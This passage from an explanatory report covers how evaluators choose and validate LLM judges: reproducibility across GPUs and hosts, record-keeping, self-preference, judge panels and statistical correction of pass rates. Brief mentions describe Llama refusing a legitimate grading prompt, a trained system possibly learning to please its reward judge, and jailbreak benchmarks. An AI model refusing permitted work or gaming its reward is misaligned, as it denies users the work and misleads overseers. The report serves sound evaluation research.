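When this mode came out in September 2025, it worked only on one or two GPUs and did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and many of the other largest open models have this design. Results can still differ between types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results on different types by using only arithmetic operations that work the same way on all of them.

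### The same weights from different hosts

Many evaluators run open judges through a hosting company, which gives them less control. The company may quantise the model, storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. It may also use the wrong chat template, the markers that separate the instructions from the user's message, so the judge receives its prompt in a different form from the one used in training. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also differ in the model variants they offer and the length of text they accept. A shorter limit could cut off part of a long conversation before it reaches the judge.

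Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated users' reports of odd benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), many cases came from wrong temperature and sampling settings, but differences between Moonshot's own service and outside hosts were also widespread. Moonshot released tests for checking a host. The tests take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot's service now fixes the temperature at 1 when Kimi reasons, so evaluators who want temperature zero must run the model elsewhere.

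Quantisation may do little harm. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a version of Kimi K3 converted to a different 4-bit format, scored within two standard errors of the original on four benchmarks. But models with similar average scores can still give different verdicts on individual items. The software developer Simon Willison warned in 2025 that knowing how a host has quantised a model may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform.

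*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) shows that a study can be hard to repeat even when it uses open models. Hung chose four open models so that others could repeat the study, but ran them all through outside services, at temperature zero. Some early Llama questions went to a different company, which ran the model in 8 bits. Some Qwen questions went to a service named after a July 2025 update. Hung describes the weights as the same, but Alibaba released that update as a separate model. The study used Mistral Large 3 through the name "mistral-large-latest", which can later point to another model. Readers would not know about these changes if Hung had not recorded them.

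### What to record

JudgeArena saves a file with every run that covers most of what another group would need.

| Record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| The exact command and every setting, including defaults | A default that changed in a later version |
| Versions of the code, Python and other software | Differences in how the program prepares or reads text |
| Hashes of the judge's prompts | Any change of wording |
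| A hash of the selected test questions | A different sample |
| Numbers of wins, losses, ties and missing verdicts | Different treatment of failures |
| Cut-off inputs and length limits reached | A judge that saw or wrote only part of a text |
| Start and end times | A hosted model that changed between runs |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code. Comparing hashes shows that two prompts differ but not how, so evaluators should publish the prompts too.

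Even in a small run, the win rate depends on how ties and missing verdicts are counted. In an example from Lushtaku and colleagues, a model has 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts, with a published win rate of 0.143. That figure counts each tie as half a win and leaves out the missing verdicts, which gives (3 + 1) / 28. Counting the missing verdicts as losses would give 0.133.

Lushtaku and colleagues' description of the file does not mention the GPU type, the exact version of the weights, or the company that ran a hosted model. These details matter for JudgeArena's results because its Gemma judge ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other hosts. They acknowledge that GPU calculations and changes to closed models can prevent exact repetition, and the same is true of hosted open models. JudgeArena also saves the verdict on each comparison, which lets others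 recalculate a score even if they can't run the judge again.

### When a closed judge is good enough

A dated version of a closed model is usually stable enough for a study that lasts a few months. Ayyagari saw no version change within any judge's runs, and the rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost the same every time. The risk is that the version will later be withdrawn, and this seems to be happening sooner with newer models. Going by the dates in their names, gpt-4-0613 was available for about 40 months, while GPT-5 mini will be available for 16 and GPT-5.4 nano for less than 13. A version can even be withdrawn during a study, as happened when the cloud service withdrew an older version of Gemini Pro that Ayyagari had planned to include.

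The best open judges are also hard to run. GLM-4.6 needs about 700 GB in 16-bit form, and a server with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB. Most groups would have to quantise it or pay a hosting company. They would still be better off than users of a closed judge, because another group could obtain the same weights years later. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 GB and fits on one large GPU, so a small laboratory that wants to control every setting would do better with a judge of that size.

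A judge becomes less suitable as the responses it grades change, even if its software stays the same. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that fine-tuned judges had trouble grading responses from newer and stronger models. *PromptOps* (2026) describes the same risk for a judge in everyday use, when users begin to ask for different things or a company changes its policies. A benchmark that keeps the same judge for five years may produce scores that are comparable from year to year but increasingly wrong.

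*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly giving the judge a fixed set of human-labelled items to find out whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the systems it grades. If its scores on those items change, the judge has changed. This test cannot detect ageing, because an unchanged judge will keep giving the old items the same scores. For that, evaluators need new human labels on recent responses. If those labels show that the judge has become unreliable, evaluators can grade one set of responses with both the old judge and its replacement to compare their scales. They can do this at any time if the old judge has open weights, but must do it before the shutdown date if it is closed.

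## How evaluators choose and check a judge

In the areas where reviewers have counted, most published evaluations still use a GPT model as the judge, and many authors do little to test that choice. Researchers who do compare candidates weigh agreement with people against price and repeatability, and they have chosen both open and closed judges. With either kind, evaluators can use human labels to measure how far the judge's mistakes distort the final score.

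### Which judges papers use

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. GPT models were judges in 36 of them and the only family of judges in 27. Llama models appeared in 8 studies, Claude in 6 and Gemini in 4. Thirteen studies had no human evaluators, and the others had a median of three. Only two of the 49 studies tested whether a judge favoured text from its own family.

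Research on languages other than English shows a similar pattern. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) covers 33 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics. It lists 26 of them as using a GPT model as a judge. Sixteen used a general open-weight model, but 12 of those also used a GPT model. Of the seven papers without a GPT judge, three used JudgeLM, which was trained to reproduce GPT-4's grades. Only one paper combined the verdicts of several judges.

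### Comparing candidates before choosing

For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) needed a judge to decide whether an attack had got a model to give a harmful response. Three experts labelled 200 responses to attacks, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. They added 100 harmless examples from an existing test and compared six candidate judges on all 300. The table leaves out one of the six, a simple program that searched for set phrases and was right only 56% of the time.

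| Judge | Access | Agreement with labels | Harmless responses called harmful | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Open-weight | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench judge | Open-weight | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | Open-weight | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |

These percentages imply 110 harmful responses and 190 harmless ones, so Llama 3 70B made 28 mistakes and GPT-4 made 29. Their accuracy was essentially equal, and the researchers chose Llama so that others could repeat the evaluation. They had to write a new prompt for it because Llama often refused when given the one they used with GPT-4. OpenAI later scheduled that version of GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026, while anyone can still download Llama 3 70B.

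*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 1,100 finance and law tasks with rubrics written by experts. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three closed models grade responses to 101 of the tasks. GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with the experts, o4-mini 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.535, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The researchers picked o4-mini because it cost less to run. They did not test an open judge, so their comparison cannot show whether one would have been good enough.

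*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and a closed model agreed most closely with the human labels. The judges applied seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the human raters' consensus labels, compared with 0.68 for an open-weight 32B Qwen model and 0.56 for the open-weight Kimi K2. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. All 448 judgments came from replies to only 16 messages, so Gemini's lead over Qwen is uncertain.

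The averages also hide large differences between criteria. Gemini matched the human labels perfectly on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, while Kimi's kappa on its worst criterion was 0.34. An evaluator who cares mostly about one criterion should choose a judge by its results on that criterion.

### Agreement with another judge

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared five models on 2,000 answers to choose a judge for a method that turns a language model's internal states into readable text. They picked the open-weight Qwen3 32B. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with GPT-4.1 mini's and 0.881 with Llama 3.3 70B's. Qwen was cheaper to run than Llama and avoided the cost and repeatability problems of a closed service. The comparison included no human labels.

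Agreement with another judge is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two judges can make the same mistakes. Suppose judge A has a correlation of r_AB with judge B, and B has a correlation of r_BH with people. A's correlation with people can then be anywhere in this range:

r_AB × r_BH ± √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BH²))

If r_AB is 0.88 and r_BH is 0.70, the range is 0.28 to 0.96. The lowest values are unlikely for a capable model, but they are still possible with a correlation of 0.88. GPT-4.1 mini is also a doubtful standard, because when Han and colleagues had judges compare factual answers with references, its kappa with people was 0.703, below Llama 3.3 70B's 0.786.

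Qwen3 32B's scores also served as rewards in training, so the trained system may have learned to produce text that Qwen in particular scores highly. This makes human labels more important. Zhao and colleagues reduced the risk of tailoring to Qwen by using a program to check names and numbers, and GPT-4.1 mini to score answers on unfamiliar kinds of text.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a stronger check, though all its judges were closed models. Five experts relabelled a sample of each judge's decisions without seeing the judge's label or the name of the graded model. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Hiding the judge's label matters because a person who sees a plausible verdict may accept it.

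### Judges that favour their own family

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own text higher than the text deserves. A high rating is not enough to prove this, since a strong model may really have written the best response. Human scores provide the necessary comparison:

self-preference = (judge's score − human score for its own text) − (judge's score − human score for other models' text)

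If a judge passes 80% of its own responses and people pass 70% of them, its pass rate for its own responses is 10 points too high. If it passes 65% of other models' responses and people pass 60% of them, its pass rate for those is 5 points too high. Its self-preference is the difference between the two errors, 5 points.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found signs that both open and closed models favor themselves or related models when judging. On questions that require several searches, models overrated themselves more than other judges overrated them. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although it was fourth in human votes.

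In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) scored judges separately on their own text and on other models' text. The models explained bugs in 57 student programs and then judged the explanations. The table shows F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.

| Judge | Access | Other models' feedback | Own feedback |
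|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3-mini | Open-weight | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The small open models were noticeably worse at judging their own feedback than other models' feedback, but Llama 3.1 70B did equally well on both. Size seems to matter more here than whether the weights are open. The small models' drops may come from leniency rather than favouritism, because most of the judges answered "yes" too often, and a lenient judge makes more mistakes on weak feedback, which small models tend to write. When the judges also received a correct description of the bug, GPT-4o did better on its own feedback (0.92) than on other models' (0.80).

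Models from the same family can also share gaps in knowledge. Li and colleagues give the example of a GPT judge that accepts a medical error in another GPT model's text because neither model recognises it as an error. Open judges have the same problem when they evaluate models from their own family.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that is not being ranked, as Reese and colleagues did. Akyürek and colleagues used an OpenAI judge for a leaderboard on which OpenAI's GPT-5 models did very well. They had checked the judge on responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they pooled the results instead of publishing error rates for each model, so readers cannot tell whether the judge gave GPT-5 more lenient scores.

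Open models give evaluators more model families from which to choose a judge. If a leaderboard already includes every major family, an evaluator can instead run two unrelated judges and check whether the ranking changes.

### Panels of smaller judges

Verga and colleagues proposed replacing GPT-4 with a panel of three cheaper models from different developers, to reduce the influence of any one model's preferences. They used Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, of which only Command R is open-weight. The table shows agreement with human labels (kappa) on three sets of factual questions, where the panel decided by majority vote.

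| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about a seventh as much, but Haiku alone was almost as good as the panel. Much of GPT-4's deficit on Natural Questions came from its prompt, since an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

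The better argument for the panel is that it treated the graded models more equally. On harder HotpotQA questions, the gap between a judge's accuracy score for a model and the human score had a standard deviation across models of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

Later tests of panels were less favourable. Koutcheme and colleagues combined three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. When given a description of the bug, the panel had a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.39 for Llama 3.1 8B alone, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. In the psychosis study, a panel of Gemini, Qwen and Kimi reached 0.74, just below the 0.75 for Gemini alone.

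Simple arithmetic explains how a panel can do worse than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right this often:

0.9 × 0.7² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7² ≈ 0.87

If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Real judges share many mistakes, so the gain is smaller. A panel is most promising when its members are about equally good and come from different model families. Several small open models are a poor substitute for one large open model that judges much better.

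### Correcting a pass rate

Human labels also allow an evaluator to correct a judge's totals. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good responses and wrongly passes 40% of bad ones. These rates are close to the earlier estimates for Gemini 3 Pro on individual constraints in IF-RewardBench. If p is the true share of good responses, the judge's pass rate will be:

observed rate = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.55p

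Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − 0.40) / 0.55

An observed pass rate of 85% implies a true rate of about 82%. The gap is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in this case. They distort comparisons between models more. Models with true pass rates of 70% and 80% would receive 78.5% and 84%, which shrinks a 10-point difference to 5.5 points. With the error rates estimated for GLM-4.6, which missed more violations, the difference would shrink to 3.7 points.

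Smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance. At pass rates near 82%, detecting the same true difference takes nearly three times as many responses with the first judge as with perfect grading.

### How many human labels are enough

The correction depends on how accurately the evaluator knows the judge's pass rates for good and bad responses. If 82% of responses are good, a random sample of 200 contains only about 36 bad ones. An estimate that the judge passes 40% of bad responses then has a 95% margin of error of 16 percentage points.

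The table shows the margin of error in estimating one model's true pass rate when the judge has graded 2,000 of its responses. The last column shows the margin the evaluator would get by ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. The margins in both columns hold only if the human labels are correct.

| Human labels | Corrected judge score | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10.6 points | ±7.6 points |
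| 200 | ±7.8 points | ±5.3 points |
| 500 | ±5.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±2.4 points |

For a single model, the human labels alone are more precise. A better way to combine them with the judge's verdicts is to estimate the share of passed responses and the share of failed responses that people consider good, then weight these shares by how often the judge passes and fails responses. With 200 labels, this gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points.

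The correction becomes worthwhile when the same set of labels is used for many models. It also works better for differences between models than for absolute scores, because any error in the 40% figure affects both models similarly. With 200 randomly sampled labels, uncertainty about the judge's rates adds an error of about 3 points either way to an estimated difference of 10 points. Chance variation in the two pass rates adds further error.

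A reasonable target is at least 100 responses that people consider bad, which reduces the margin of error on the false-pass rate to about 10 percentage points. At the proportions used here, that would mean labeling around 550 randomly chosen responses. Deliberately adding responses that the judge failed would require fewer labels, but would make the judge look stricter than it is unless the evaluator adjusts for the selection.

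### When the correction fails

A shared correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake equally often on every model. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of attacks spread over several messages, found otherwise for the open-weight judge Llama Guard, whose agreement with people (kappa) was 0.12 on Qwen3 8B's responses and 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B's.

Different proportions of harmful responses explain only part of that range. Llama Guard agreed with people on 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's responses and 93% of Llama 3.1 8B's, although the kappas imply similar chance agreement for both. Its error rates must have differed between the two models, so one formula could not correct both scores. Self-preference causes the same problem, because a judge that is lenient towards its own text needs a separate correction for that text.

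A judge's error rates can also depend on how prompts are worded. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research integrity, compared two closed judges with three annotators on about 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.857 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.868, but both agreed with the annotators least when the prompt concealed its purpose. An evaluator who measured error rates on openly worded prompts and used them to correct scores on concealed ones would correct too little.

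The formula sometimes gives an impossible result. By Chao and colleagues' figures, Llama 3 70B detects 94.5% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 11.6% of harmless ones. If it judges that an attack succeeded 5% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.116) / 0.829, or −8%. The judge's false-alarm rate on those responses must therefore be lower than in the labelled set, perhaps because most of them are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

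The formula cannot correct the results of a judge that barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. If the judge passes 90% of good responses and 80% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.10, so any error in the observed rate becomes ten times as large.

### Finding doubtful verdicts

Correcting a total does not show which verdicts are wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) try to find the wrong verdicts without human labels. They take the probability each judge on a panel assigns to one response being better than the other, then use a statistical model to predict that probability from the other judges' answers.

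The method looks for three warning signs: the predicted preference is close to 50%, a judge's probability is uncertain or conflicts with the prediction, or changes in the order of the responses or the wording of the rubric shift the probabilities. It converts each sign into a percentile z, measured against other unlabelled items, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

For one LLMBar pair, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.794. Three of the five judges chose the wrong response.

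Across five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong 27% of the time on average, but only 14.7% of the time on the half of the items that the method rated least risky. Ranking items by how close the panel's average probability was to 50% gave an error rate of 17.4% for the lowest-risk half, so the extra modelling helped modestly. The method can also catch some errors that a vote count would miss. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the wrong response, but the method flagged the item because their probabilities shifted sharply when the order of the responses changed.

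A better judge may help more than a risk score. The panel was wrong on 37% of the LLMBar pairs and on 24% of those in the low-risk half. In Subramanian's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 alone was wrong on about 9%. Computing the risk score also requires the probability of each verdict, which a closed service may not provide.

An evaluator can send the riskiest items to people for review. The resulting labels should not be used directly in the correction formula, because the judge makes more mistakes on these items than on typical ones. The evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate the judge's usual error rates.

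### Reporting how the judge was chosen

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes five forms with 45 questions for anyone who publishes results from a judge. The forms cover the setting, the grading criteria, the trials of different judges, the final system and the evidence that it works. Researchers report the judge's family, version, size and date of access, and whether it is proprietary. If it is, they also report whether they offer an open alternative. The questions come from a review of existing research, and the paper does not test whether answering them improves evaluations.

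It is especially useful to know which models, prompts and settings the researchers tried before choosing a judge. Suppose they test 20 prompts on the same 100 labelled responses, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If the prompts' mistakes are independent, the best one will typically score about 87% by luck. Readers who see only that score will overestimate the judge's accuracy. Testing the chosen prompt on new labelled responses gives a fairer estimate.
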